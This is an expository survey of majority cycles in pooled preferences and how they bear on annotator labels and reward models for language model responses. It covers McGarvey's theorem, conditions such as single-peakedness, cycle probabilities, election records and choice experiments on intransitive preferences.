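The polytope limits how strong majorities can be, but not their directions. McGarvey proved in 1953 that for any choice of a winner in every pair, however cyclic, some group of consistent rankers has exactly those majorities. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) states a version of the theorem that also allows ties.

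The construction uses two rankings for each pair. To make A beat B, one annotator ranks A first, B second and the other items below them in some order. The other annotator ranks those items in the reverse order, followed by A and then B. *Manipulation Can Be Hard in Tractable Voting Systems Even for Constant-Sized Coalitions* (2011) gives the four-item example ABCD and DCAB. Both annotators prefer A to B, but they disagree about each of the other five pairs, so their votes on those pairs cancel. Repeating this for every pair produces the whole pattern. For the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the construction gives two copies each of ABC, BCA and CAB, which is the original three-ranking pool doubled.

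The construction needs n(n − 1) annotators for n items and gives each winner a probability of only 1/2 + 1/(n(n − 1)), which is about 0.58 for four items and 0.51 for ten. Shelah reports in *What majority decisions are possible* that Stearns later reduced the number of annotators to about n, and Erdős and Moser reduced it to the order of n/log n. Debord extended the theorem from the winners to the size of each lead, showing that any set of leads, counted in annotators, is possible if they are all even or all odd. The triangle inequalities still hold, because the group may have to be so large that each lead is a small fraction of it.

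Small panels cannot produce every pattern. Three annotators can produce any pattern on up to seven items, but not every pattern on eight. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan show in *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026) that five annotators can produce any pattern on up to twelve items, but not every pattern on 22. The smallest number of items at which five annotators fail is unknown. They also cannot produce one 23-item pattern in which each item beats exactly eleven others. An earlier team's program ran on that pattern for six weeks without an answer, while Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan's search took 22 hours on a laptop. If the same five people compared every pair and produced a pattern that five strict rankings cannot produce, at least one of them did not follow a strict ranking.

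### Conditions that rule out cycles

Pooled preferences have no cycles if the annotators' rankings have enough in common. In the simplest case, more than half of the annotators share the same ranking, so the majority preference on every pair follows that ranking.

A pool can also avoid cycles without such a bloc. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that single-peaked preferences are enough. Suppose the items lie along a line, such as responses ordered from shortest to longest. Preferences are single-peaked if each annotator has a favourite length and likes a response less the further it is from that length in either direction. If A is short, B medium and C long, nobody puts B last. An annotator who likes short responses best ranks them ABC, one who likes long responses best ranks them CBA, and one who likes medium responses best may put either A or C second.

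A three-item cycle among exact rankers needs ABC, BCA and CAB all present, or their opposites CBA, ACB and BAC. Each set contains a ranking with B last (CAB in one, ACB in the other), which single-peakedness rules out, so neither set can be complete. Single-peakedness also means that when an odd number of annotators are ordered by the length of their favourite response, the middle annotator's favourite wins. It beats any longer response because the middle annotator and everyone on the shorter side prefer it, and together they are more than half. For the same reason, it beats any shorter response with the support of the middle annotator and everyone on the longer side.

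Amartya Sen generalised the idea in 1966 as value restriction, which requires that among any three items, at least one has a position (best, middle or worst) in which no annotator puts it. Single-peakedness is the case in which the middle item is never worst. The general condition works for the same reason. Together, the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB put every item in every position once, and so do their three reversals, so excluding any item from any position removes a ranking from each set. Ties can still violate WST, as in the earlier pool split evenly between BCA and CAB, where C is never last.

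In a large pool, each of the six rankings is probably held by someone, so value restriction is unlikely to hold exactly. But a weaker condition is enough to rule out a strict cycle. *A general concept of majority rule* (Regenwetter, Marley and Grofman, 2002) defines a ranking's net probability as its probability minus that of its opposite, and the condition is that the rankings with positive net probability satisfy value restriction.

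For example, suppose the shares are

- ABC 32%, CBA 10%
- BCA 18%, ACB 5%
- BAC 20%, CAB 15%

All six rankings are present, so value restriction fails. After cancelling each ranking against its reverse, ABC has a surplus of 22 percentage points, BCA 13 and BAC 5. None of these three puts B last, so the majorities cannot form a cycle. They rank the items A, B, C, since 52% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 57% prefer A to C.

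For three items, the net version is also nearly necessary. If it fails, there is a strict cycle unless one surplus is at least as large as the other two combined.

### Whether the conditions survive noise

These results all assume that annotators follow their rankings exactly. Whether the results still hold under noise depends on the kind of noise and how evenly it affects the annotators.

If everyone gives the wrong answer equally often, but less than half the time, every pooled probability stays on the same side of 1/2, and no majority changes. If some annotators are more careless than others, their votes count for less. An annotator type with share w and error rate e affects the majorities as though its share were w · (1 − 2e). Single-peakedness and value restriction survive this, because they depend only on which rankings are present. A majority bloc may not. Suppose 55% of a pool rank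 A, B, C but answer wrongly 30% of the time, while 25% rank B, C, A and 20% rank C, A, B without error. The bloc's effective weight falls to 22%, and the pool forms a cycle:

p(A,B) = 0.55 · 0.7 + 0.20 = 0.585

p(B,C) = 0.55 · 0.7 + 0.25 = 0.635

p(C,A) = 0.55 · 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.615

The net version is vulnerable in the same way, because unequal error rates also change the surpluses.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators err more often when two items are close. Suppose they are all equally decisive, with the scores of 2s, s and 0 used earlier, and let u, v and w again be the surpluses of ABC, BCA and CAB. Let r be the amount by which a score gap of 2s raises a choice probability above 1/2, divided by the amount for a gap of s. The pool then has a cycle from A to B to C and back exactly when

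u + w > r · v

u + v > r · w

v + w > r · u

The ratio r is 1 for exact rankers and between 1 and 2 for noisy ones, because the logistic curve rises but flattens. Adding the conditions in pairs shows that u, v and w must all be positive, so a larger r makes the conditions harder to meet. The same holds for the reverse cycle. Noise of this kind can therefore remove a three-item cycle but never create one, so every condition above still applies. For example, the earlier cyclic pool with surpluses of 13, 11 and 10 points is no longer cyclic at s = 1, where r is about 1.65 and the third condition fails because 21 is less than 21.4.

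This argument holds only if annotators are equally decisive, and it covers only three items. In a longer list, A and B may be adjacent in one annotator's ranking and five places apart in another's, so annotators with the same spacing between ranks can still differ in how firmly they prefer one to the other.

When annotators differ in decisiveness, a pool can meet all the conditions and still produce a cycle. In the earlier pool, 60% mildly preferred C to B to A, while 40% firmly held the opposite ranking. One ranking has a majority, B is never last, and only one ranking has a surplus, yet the pooled preferences favor A over B, B over C and C over A.

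This happens because a mildly decisive annotator sometimes chooses as if holding a different ranking, including ones that put B last. If we count these momentary rankings instead of the settled ones, the surpluses are about 12 points for ABC, 9 for BCA and 9 for CAB, which together can produce a cycle. So single-peaked opinions about length, for example, do not guarantee acyclic labels if the annotators who favour short answers are much more decisive than those who favour long ones.

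## How likely cycles are: calculations and election records

Majorities can form a cycle on any set of three or more items. Calculating how often they do requires an assumption about where the rankings come from. Most of the literature uses what voting theorists call the impartial culture, in which each voter draws a ranking at random and all rankings are equally likely.

### Uniformly drawn rankings

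With three items and three voters, there are 6 · 6 · 6 = 216 equally likely combinations of rankings. A cycle occurs only when the voters hold ABC, BCA and CAB, one each, or the three opposite rankings, one each. Three voters can hold either set in six ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle, a probability of 1/18, or about 5.6%.

Maassen and Bezembinder, in *Generating random weak orders and the probability of a Condorcet winner*, derive a formula that yields the same figure and extends to more items. Let each voter give every item a random score between 0 and 1 and rank the items by score, which makes all rankings equally likely. If the three voters give an item the scores x, y and z, at least two of them place it above a given rival with probability

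S = xy + xz + yz − 2xyz

With those scores fixed, the item's contests against different rivals are independent, so it beats all n − 1 of them with probability S^(n−1). Averaging this over all values of x, y and z and multiplying by n gives the probability of a Condorcet winner, an item that a majority prefers to each of the others. This probability is 17/18 for three items and 8/9 for four. With three items and an odd number of voters, there is always a cycle if there is no Condorcet winner. With four or more items, a cycle can also form among the items the winner beats, so cycles are more common than the absence of a winner.

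Adding voters raises the three-item figure only a little. It is 8.7% for 101 voters and approaches a limit of about 8.8%, which Guilbaud calculated in 1952:

1/4 − (3/(2π)) · arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.0877

The probability of a cycle would be 1/4 if the three majorities were independent, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. They are not independent, because a voter who prefers A to B and B to C cannot also prefer C to A. In a large group, any two of the leads of A over B, B over C and C over A have a correlation of −1/3, which makes all three less likely to have the same sign, as a cycle requires.

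The number of items matters much more. In Merrill's 1984 simulations, with 25 voters and rankings drawn uniformly at random, 8.4% of elections with three candidates had no Condorcet winner, compared with 24.2% with five and 47.5% with ten.

### The share of populations that cycle

In an impartial culture every pair is tied, and the figures above give the chance that a group drawn from it forms a cycle. A separate question is how many populations are cyclic themselves. Liu and colleagues drew the shares of the six rankings at random, with every mixture equally likely, and found a cycle in about 6% of cases. This agrees with the classical result of Gehrlein and Fishburn, who obtained 1/16, or 6.25%, in 1976. The surpluses of each ranking over its opposite, which decide whether three items form a cycle, give a short derivation:

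1. To draw six shares uniformly, one can draw six independent numbers from an exponential distribution and divide each by their total. The division does not affect whether there is a cycle, so it can be left out.
2. Each surplus is then the difference between two exponential numbers. It is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its size again follows an exponential distribution. The three surpluses have the same sign with probability 2/8 = 1/4.
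3. For a cycle, the largest surplus must also be smaller in size than the other two combined. One exponential number exceeds the sum of two others with probability 1/4. Any of the three could be the one that does, so the condition fails with probability 3/4 and holds with probability 1/4.
4. The probability of a cycle is 1/4 · 1/4 = 1/16.

The probability of a cycle depends on how the random population is drawn. Gehrlein and Lepelley drew the number of voters with each ranking independently, anywhere from zero to a common maximum, and obtained a limiting probability of 11/120, about 9.2%. Calculations like this do not estimate how often real populations are cyclic, because real preferences do not come from a uniform draw.

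### Why uniform rankings are close to a worst case

*The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles* (Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman, 2003) proves that, for very large groups choosing among three items, the impartial culture has the highest probability of a cycle among all populations that satisfy weak stochastic transitivity (WST).

Suppose the population prefers A to B, however narrowly. By WST, it must also prefer A to C or C to B. A cycle in either direction would reverse one of the population's majorities, and the chance of that falls to zero as the group grows. So cycles persist in large groups only if all three pairs are exactly tied in the population.

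Among tied populations, a cycle is most likely when all six rankings are equally common. If half the population ranks A, B, C and half ranks C, B, A, a group with an odd number of members never produces a cycle, because a majority of its members share the same ranking. If every ranking is as common as its opposite, and B is in the middle for 80% of voters and A and C for 10% each, the formula in the proof gives a limiting probability of 5.7%.

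Cycles are also rarer when voters are indifferent between some items. When Jones and co-authors let 1,000,001 simulated voters rank items as equal, the probability of a cycle fell from 8.8% to 5.6%. Tsetlin and colleagues argue that this effect is not specific to indifference, because any departure from a uniform distribution of rankings lowers the probability, provided the population does not itself violate WST. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the same holds for more than three items.

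The impartial culture is also unstable. *Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles* (List 2001) shows that a slight departure from it typically makes the probability of a cycle fall to zero as the number of voters grows. The probability rises to one if the departure favours the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB together, as in Condorcet's paradox. A large group drawn from the impartial culture is in effect a slight departure in a random direction, so about 8.8% of such departures lead to a cycle. List thinks the fall to zero is more plausible in practice, partly because real elections have produced so few cycles.

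### What happens as responses are added

A language model can produce far more than three responses to a prompt. Liu and colleagues prove that if at least three annotators each rank n responses, the probability of a cycle somewhere among the responses is at least

1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂ · n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The chance of avoiding cycles therefore shrinks exponentially as responses are added. Theorem 2.2 in their paper, which the *Annals of Statistics* has accepted, establishes this for uniform rankings.

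The proof for three annotators splits the responses into separate groups of three. Under uniform rankings, the orders within different groups are independent, and each group avoids a cycle with probability 17/18. With n responses there are ⌊n/3⌋ groups, so the chance that none has a cycle is (17/18)^⌊n/3⌋. The probability of a cycle is therefore at least 16% for 10 responses, 44% for 30 and 85% for 100.

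The argument is different for four annotators because they can't produce a cycle of three responses. Each of the cycle's three comparisons would need a strict majority of three votes, for a total of nine, but each ranking can supply at most two, for a total of eight. The proof therefore uses groups of four responses, where a cycle through all four requires the rankings ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, or a relabelled version of them. These rankings occur on average only once in 2,304 draws, so the proof guarantees a cycle with probability at least one half only when there are about 6,400 responses or more.

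The true probabilities are higher than these lower bounds, because the proof uses only three of the 120 groups of three that ten responses contain. For 25 annotators and ten responses, the same argument gives a lower bound of about 23%, but in Merrill's simulations 47.5% of cases had no Condorcet winner, and cycles can also occur when there is one.

Theorem 2.3 extends the result to the Luce model, in which some responses are better than others. Each response i has a positive weight λ(i). An annotator builds a ranking from the top by repeatedly picking one of the remaining responses, each with a probability proportional to its weight. Equal weights give uniform rankings. The theorem requires all weights to lie between two positive limits, A and B, and for three annotators, or for five or more, the proof gives

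P(cycle) ≥ 1 − exp(−(A²/(6B²))^m · (n − 2)/3)

where m is the number of annotators. The growth is in the number of responses, and adding annotators weakens the guarantee. If the largest weight is twice the smallest, the factor in front of (n − 2)/3 is (1/24)^m. With three annotators, the bound reaches one half at about 29,000 responses, and with five at about 17 million.

The actual probabilities are again much higher. For three annotators and three responses with weights 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities of the 12 cyclic cases add up to about 2.5%, compared with 5.6% for equal weights.

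As the number of responses, n, grows, the probability of at least one cycle rises much faster than the probability that there is no overall winner. Liu and colleagues show that with three annotators, the probability of a Condorcet winner, a response that beats all the others, falls roughly as 1/√n. With larger odd numbers of annotators, it falls faster, at a rate approaching 1/n. A set of responses can therefore contain many cycles and still have a Condorcet winner.

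### Cycles in a panel and cycles in the population

The cycles in these theorems are majorities within a panel, meaning the particular annotators who ranked the responses. The population from which they come has no cycle. Under the Luce model, a random annotator ranks i above j with probability

p(i,j) = λ(i) / (λ(i) + λ(j))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the logarithm of the weight as the score, so the population satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. If the weights differ, a large enough panel will recover their order.

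Liu and colleagues conclude from the theorems that a reward model will, with high probability, fail to capture human preferences accurately. This follows for the panel's majorities, because no set of scores can agree with a cycle. But under the Luce model, one score per response reproduces the population's probabilities exactly. The theorem therefore shows that panels of a fixed size will misjudge some of the population's majorities, and it gives no reason to expect a cycle in the population.

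For any fixed panel, however large, the probability still approaches one as responses are added, because the weights are bounded and more responses crowd them closer together. If 100 responses have weights spread evenly (on a logarithmic scale) between 1 and 2, the population prefers each to the next with probability 0.502. A lead of two standard errors on such a pair would require more than 300,000 labels. The cycles that remain in a large panel therefore mostly connect responses that the population values almost equally. Liu and colleagues leave open what happens when the numbers of annotators and responses grow together, and note that in practice annotators rank only a few responses.

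The probability of a three-item cycle in panels of different sizes shows how far a panel can differ from its population. These probabilities are calculated, using normal approximations for the larger panels.

| Population | Its majorities | 3 annotators | 101 annotators | 10,001 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, BCA and CAB, one third each | cycle | 22% | over 99% | over 99% |
| All six rankings equally common | all tied | 5.6% | 8.7% | 8.8% |
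| Luce model, weights 4, 2 and 1 | A, B, C | 2.5% | under 0.1% | almost 0 |
| ABC 52%, BCA 24%, CAB 24% | A, B, C | 18% | 34% | 0.003% |

The last population follows an example that Tsetlin and colleagues use to show that their worst-case result requires very large groups. The population has no cycle, but a panel drawn from it forms one whenever ABC makes up less than half of the panel, which happens in about a third of panels of 101. A panel of three is nearly as likely to form a cycle here as in the cyclic population of the first row, so we can't tell from a single small panel which kind of population it came from.

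Clear majorities in the population make this unlikely. If the majority leads by at least ten percentage points on every pair, Tsetlin and colleagues calculate that a panel of 951 has at most about a 0.1% chance of getting any given pair wrong. The chance of a cycle is then at most 0.3% for three items and 4.5% for ten.

### Small samples of real voters

Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman (2002), in *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, used real preferences to measure how panels differ from populations. They took eight national election surveys from the United States, Germany and France, each with three parties or candidates, and treated the respondents as the population. They drew 10,000 random samples of each size and checked whether each sample's majorities formed a cycle or matched those of the full survey.

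| Population | Sample size | Cycle | Correct winner | Correct full order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German voters, 1976 | 3 | 2% | 46% | 11% |
| US voters, 1996 | 20 | under 1% | 86% | 58% |
| US voters, 1996 | 101 | negligible | over 99% | 92% |
| French Communists, 1988 | 3 | none found | over 99% | over 76% |

Even in the smallest samples, cycles were rarer than under uniform rankings. Samples much more often produced a transitive order that differed from the population's. In samples of three German voters from 1976, three wrong orders were each at least twice as likely as the right one, and even samples of 2,000 gave the right winner only about 81% of the time. The French Communists agreed with one another so closely that a sample of three usually gave the right result.

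In *On the probabilities of correct or incorrect majority preference relations* (2003), Tsetlin and Regenwetter argue that acting on a wrong majority order may harm a society far more than cycles do. The same concern applies to a panel of three annotators, because a cycle at least shows that there is a problem, while a wrong ranking without a cycle looks like a clean result.

### The record of elections

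Cycles are also rare in real electorates, although the counts vary with how researchers choose their cases. Van Deemen's 2014 review covered studies of 265 elections and found 25 cycles, or 9.4%. This rate is probably too high as a general estimate because, as Gehrlein and Lepelley note, researchers are more likely to report an election with a cycle than one without. Van Deemen considered it unsettled whether cycles matter in practice.

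Collections that include every available election give lower figures. Tideman and Plassmann extracted 883 three-candidate contests from the ranked ballots of 84 elections held by the Electoral Reform Society in Britain, and found cycles in 0.7% of them. In the American National Election Studies surveys from 1970 to 2004, the rate was 0.4%. A database of 189 ranked elections in the United States between 2004 and 2022 contains one cycle, in a 2021 race for a Minneapolis City Council seat.

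The largest collection, which Barbaro and Kurella examined in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (2025), has 253 election polls from 59 countries. They reported one cycle in their working paper, but in the published version they found no robust evidence of a cycle in any of the elections.

Large electorates occasionally produce cycles. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, found one in a poll that asked Danish voters to compare possible prime ministers in pairs. A 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, also had a cycle, but one of the majorities in it was only 48 votes (11,370 to 11,322). According to Regenwetter and colleagues, the few known cycles tend to involve low-ranked options that voters cannot easily tell apart. We would expect this if many of these cycles came from near-ties.

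### From candidates to free-text responses

Election records are only a rough guide to how often cycles occur in preferences over language model responses. Most of the studies cover three candidates or a handful of parties, which voters tend to place on a shared scale, such as left to right. If preferences are single-peaked on that scale, a cycle is impossible. Electorates are also large enough to make accidental cycles rare, while a dataset may have only three to five annotators per comparison.

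Free-text responses can differ in several ways at once, and a model can produce a slightly altered version of any of them. Suppose three annotators judge responses by length and formality. Each has an ideal combination of the two, which is a point on a plane, and prefers whichever response is closer to it. If the three ideal points form a triangle, no response can beat all possible others:

1. Draw a line along each side of the triangle. No response lies on all three lines, so at least one line misses it.
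2. Moving the response straight towards that line brings it closer to both annotators at the ends of that side.
3. Two of the three annotators therefore prefer the altered response to the original.

McKelvey showed in 1979 that cycles in such spaces can extend across the entire set of options. But when Merrill simulated 201 voters choosing among five candidates in two or four dimensions, he found cycles in 2% of cases or fewer. So cycles can be rare even when voters disagree along several dimensions, as long as there are few options and many voters.

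Online polls on non-political questions may be a closer comparison, since the groups are often small and the options varied. Myers, who runs a free polling service, analysed 10,354 such polls. Of those with at least 10 votes, 17% had no Condorcet winner, but the share fell to 2.1% for polls with at least 100 votes and 1.2% for those with at least 300. Some of this decline may reflect differences in subject between larger and smaller polls, but we would also expect it if most of the cycles came from small groups.

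Election records can also overstate how likely cycles are among annotators. Many prompts have a correct answer, and annotators who recognise it will agree more closely than voters do. Cycles should be rarer on these prompts than in elections or on prompts that ask for advice, opinions or creative writing.

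## What choice experiments show about people

Pooled choices can form a cycle because consistent people disagree, because one person's ranking changes, or because people have cyclic preferences of their own. Psychologists and economists have tried since the 1950s to tell these explanations apart, mostly by having people choose between gambles.

### May's students

*Intransitivity, Utility, and the Aggregation of Preference Patterns* (1954), by the American mathematician Kenneth May, reports one of the first choice experiments. May asked 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. A was very intelligent, plain and well off. B was intelligent, very good-looking and poor. C was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. From best to worst, the order is ABC by intelligence, BCA by looks and CAB by wealth. These are the three rankings in Condorcet's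 paradox.

The group's majorities formed a cycle. A beat B by 39 votes to 23, B beat C by 57 to 5, and C beat A by 33 to 29. But 17 of the students also made these cyclic choices individually. Anyone who always picked the partner ahead on two of the three criteria would make the same choices.

Even the totals show that some students chose cyclically. The winning votes add up to 129, but 62 students with strict rankings could contribute at most two each, or 124 in total. A cyclic student contributes three, so at least five students must have been cyclic. Without the 17 students who were cyclic, the group has no cycle, since the other 45 prefer B to A by 23 to 22, A to C by 29 to 16, and B to C by 40 to 5.

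However, each student answered each question only once. A student who ranks the partners A, B, C but mistakenly picks C over A gives the same answers as a student with a cyclic preference.

### Tversky's gambles

Amos Tversky dealt with this problem by repeating the choices. In the main experiment of *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), eight participants chose between five gambles, each with a stated chance of winning a stated prize. From one gamble to the next, the chance of winning rose slightly and the prize fell slightly. Participants saw each of the ten pairs 20 times, with other choices in between so that they would not remember their answers.

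Tversky expected some people to ignore small differences in probability and take the larger prize, but to take the better odds when the difference was large. They would then prefer each gamble to the next but prefer the last to the first. He had picked the eight participants from 18 volunteers because a screening task suggested they were prone to such choices. When their majority choices violated weak stochastic transitivity (WST), he concluded that their preferences were intransitive.

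In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data and found only one of the violations statistically significant. The standard test compares data with exact predicted values, but WST only requires probabilities to lie within a range. If the data fall just outside that range, the best-fitting permitted probabilities lie on the edge of the range, where the usual chi-square distribution gives the wrong significance level.

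The correction received little attention. Regenwetter and colleagues found over 600 citations of Tversky's article in 20 years, but fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's. They also counted 110 later studies that still credited Tversky with demonstrating violations of transitivity or rational choice. In 2005, however, Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson compared several models using Bayesian methods and found support for Tversky's conclusion, although they did not include a mixture of consistent rankings among those models.

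### Testing for a mixture of rankings

Regenwetter and colleagues reject WST as a test of individual transitivity chiefly because a person whose ranking changes but is always consistent can violate it, as the adviser with three classrooms does. They also consider it too strict. With five items, WST in practice requires the majority choices to follow one of 120 strict rankings, but there are over 1,000 times as many transitive relations if people may be indifferent or leave some pairs unranked. A person who is indifferent but has to choose will pick each option about half the time, so a small sample of their choices can easily form a majority cycle by chance.

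They also don't think researchers should simply count cycles. Suppose someone prefers the higher-numbered of any two items numbered 0 to 101, with one exception. Preferring 0 to 2 creates one cycle, while preferring 0 to 101 creates 100, even though either exception departs from the ranking on only one pair.

Their alternative is to check the triangle inequalities. With up to five items, this tests whether the choice proportions lie inside the linear ordering polytope. The test accounts for the edge problem by adjusting the test statistic's expected distribution to the polytope's shape near the best-fitting point. Near a flat face, for example, about half of chance deviations fall inside the polytope and count as perfect fits, which halves the usual p-value.

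They first applied the test to 107 data sets that pooled choices across participants, including May's. Twelve lay outside the polytope, four of them significantly at the 5% level. If every pool were a mixture of rankings, chance alone would produce about five significant results.

We can infer little about individuals from this result, because a good fit only means that consistent people could have produced the totals. Regenwetter and colleagues also put little weight on it, because the choices may not have been independent. Some of the studies did not place other questions between related choices, and some let participants go back and change their answers.

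They then tested Tversky's eight participants individually.

| Participant | Triangle inequalities violated, out of 20 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | .34 |
| 2 | 2 | .59 |
| 3 | 7 | .01 |
| 4 | 2 | .25 |
| 5 | 1 | .20 |
| 6 | 5 | .05 |
| 7 | 0 | perfect fit |
| 8 | 0 | perfect fit |

Six of the eight participants fell outside the polytope, but only participant 3 was clearly further outside than chance would explain. Participant 6 was borderline. Participant 1 violated six inequalities, but the violations were so small that they were weaker evidence than participant 5's single violation. Regenwetter and colleagues suggest that the one clear rejection could be a false alarm, since Tversky had selected these eight from a larger group.

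### Eighteen unselected participants

Regenwetter and colleagues ran their own experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student saw three sets of five gambles and chose between every pair within a set 20 times. The first set used Tversky's gambles at 2007 prices, from a 7/24 chance of $28.00 to an 11/24 chance of $22.40. The second also had cash prizes, but every gamble had the same average payoff of $8.80, which made the choices harder. The third offered gift certificates worth, for example, about 40 film rentals or 15 sandwiches. Each student made 818 choices, including practice rounds and distractors, and played one of their chosen gambles for real.

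The choice proportions of four students fell outside the polytope in the first set, eight in the second and six in the third. Only two of these violations were statistically significant, both from participant 16 in the two cash sets. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that 54 tests would produce more than two false positives on average.

The two results are harder to dismiss together, because each had a p-value below .01. If the tests were independent, the chance that any of 18 consistent people would get p-values this low on both cash sets would be about 0.2%. Participant 16 may well have departed from the model, though perhaps only by making frequent errors on one difficult pair.

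Regenwetter and colleagues checked that the test could detect violations by simulating data from 1,000 patterns drawn at random from outside the polytope. With 20 choices per pair, the test rejected 76.6% of them. This is good average power against such patterns, but the test cannot detect cyclic preferences that average out to a pattern inside the polytope. Regenwetter and colleagues accepted that a mixture of intransitive preferences might also fit their data, but they favoured the mixture of rankings as the simpler explanation.

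Other researchers have since used the test on individuals. For example, *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* (2022) applied it to 15 choices per pair to distinguish changing preferences from cyclic ones.

### Birnbaum's counterexample

In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) agreed that the evidence against transitivity was weak and that WST was a poor test. But he argued that the triangle inequality has the same weakness, because it also uses only the proportion of choices for each pair. He compared two sets of 100 blocks, where a block is one round of choices on all three pairs. Each set could come from one person or from 100 different people.

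| Choices in a block | Consistent set | Cyclic set |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking ABC | 33 | 0 |
| Ranking BCA | 34 | 0 |
| Ranking CAB | 33 | 0 |
| A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 |
| B over A, C over B, A over C | 0 | 34 |
| **p(A,B)** | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| **p(B,C)** | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| **p(C,A)** | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The two sets have almost identical pooled proportions, even though every block in the first set is consistent and every block in the second is cyclic. Both sets violate weak stochastic transitivity (WST) and satisfy the triangle inequality.

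If a share f of the blocks cycle in one direction and the rest cycle in the other, p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(C,A) all equal f. The triangle inequalities require their sum to be between 1 and 2, so the test doesn't detect the cyclic blocks when f is between 1/3 and 2/3. It can detect cyclic people only when enough of them cycle in the same direction, as May's students did.

People with cyclic preferences can produce a pool that has no cycle. In a footnote to *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, Birnbaum (2020) considers a pool where one third cycle in one direction, one third cycle in the other, and one third rank the items A, B, C. The opposing cycles cancel, leaving p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(A,C) all at 2/3. These proportions satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, although two thirds of the people have cyclic preferences.

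### Whether choices are independent

Birnbaum also objects to the statistics. Regenwetter and colleagues assume that participants draw a new ranking for each choice, so one answer gives no information about the next, and that the probabilities stay the same throughout the experiment.

Birnbaum tested this on data from his 2007 study with Gutierrez, in which 327 people made each choice twice. For one pair, 181 people chose the safer gamble both times, 75 chose the riskier one both times, and 71 switched. If the two answers had been independent, about 146 people would have switched. All ten pairs showed strong dependence of this kind, as expected from a group of people with different but fairly stable preferences.

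He also found dependence within individuals in the experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues. For 15 of the 18 participants, rounds of choices close together resembled each other more than rounds far apart. If similarity were unrelated to distance, a result this lopsided would have a probability of about .004. The participants' preferences seem to have drifted during the experiment.

The triangle inequality holds for any average of rankings, whatever order they occur in, so this dependence does not affect it. The dependence does affect the p-values, because 20 choices that tend to repeat one another contain less information than 20 independent ones, and the proportions therefore vary more by chance than the test assumes. Correcting for this would generally weaken the evidence for cyclic preferences from the few significant violations.

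### Separating errors from preferences

Birnbaum prefers a true-and-error model. In this model, a person's preferences may be consistent or cyclic, but they stay fixed during a block, and the person sometimes answers wrongly by accident. Each pair has its own error rate e, below 1/2, and errors are independent.

Asking the same question twice in a block makes it possible to estimate the error rate. Someone with a fixed preference switches only by making exactly one error, which has probability 2e(1 − e). If a share p of the participants truly prefer the safer gamble, then

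P(safer gamble both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

In the example above, 71 of the 327 people (about 22%) switched, which gives an error rate of 12%. The model then estimates that 72% truly preferred the safer gamble. It fitted all ten pairs in the 2007 data with the same number of parameters as the independence model, which failed on all of them.

The same method separates accidental cycles from real ones. Suppose people err on 10% of their choices. Someone who ranks A over B over C will appear to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A if they err only on the choice between A and C. This happens in about 8% of blocks (0.9 · 0.9 · 0.1), and in both of two given blocks only 0.7% of the time. Someone whose true preference is that cycle shows it in both blocks 53% of the time. At an error rate of 30%, the figures for two blocks are about 2% and 12%, so seeing the cycle twice is much weaker evidence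 that it is real.

Birnbaum constructed an example of 200 blocks to show how the methods can disagree. The pooled probabilities p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(C,A) were 0.795, 0.600 and 0.595. Their sum is 1.99, just within the limit of 2, so the triangle inequality holds. But the same cycle appeared in 71 of the blocks. The true-and-error model fitted the full patterns closely with a mix of 66% cyclic preferences and 34% one consistent ranking. Birnbaum found no version without cyclic preferences that fitted acceptably.

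Birnbaum found much less evidence of cycles in real data. In the 2007 study, he and Gutierrez estimated that only about 1% of participants were truly intransitive on the three gambles they analysed this way. He found one suspicious case in the experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues. On 12 of 20 rounds, participant 4 chose C over B, D over C and E over D, but B over E. If a person draws a consistent ranking independently for each choice, the probability of this cycle in any round is at most (3/4)⁴, or about 32%, and the probability of seeing it in 12 or more rounds is at most about .008. Birnbaum was unsure whether the result was real, because five items include five different sets of four in which such a cycle could appear. The same person's p-value on the polytope test had been .09.

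In a reply published the same year, Regenwetter, Dana, Davis-Stober and Guo argued that analysing whole patterns has problems too. Five items allow 1,024 patterns, too many to estimate from a modest number of blocks. If researchers divide the choices into the wrong blocks, intransitive preferences can look transitive. The method still assumes that the blocks are independent. Three items allow only eight patterns, so the first problem is smaller, but the other two remain if preferences drift.

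### Lotteries designed to produce cycles

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, repeated whole sets of choices and looked for gambles that would make people cycle. They based their lotteries on the Steinhaus–Trybuła paradox, in which independent random values beat one another in a circle. In their fourth set, each amount is in pounds and has a probability of 1/3:

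- X pays 15, 15 or 3
- Y pays 10, 10 or 10
- Z pays 27, 5 or 5

X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, Y more than Z with probability 2/3, and Z more than X with probability 5/9. Someone who always picks the option more likely to pay more would therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X.

One hundred students judged 11 such sets, making each choice twice. For the fourth set, 59 students cycled in the first round, but in the opposite direction, choosing Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z. Twenty-six gave the same cyclic answers in both rounds. Across the ten main sets, students gave the same three answers in both rounds 366 times, and 117 of these repeated patterns were cyclic. In the ninth set, a control, only one of the 52 repeated patterns was cyclic.

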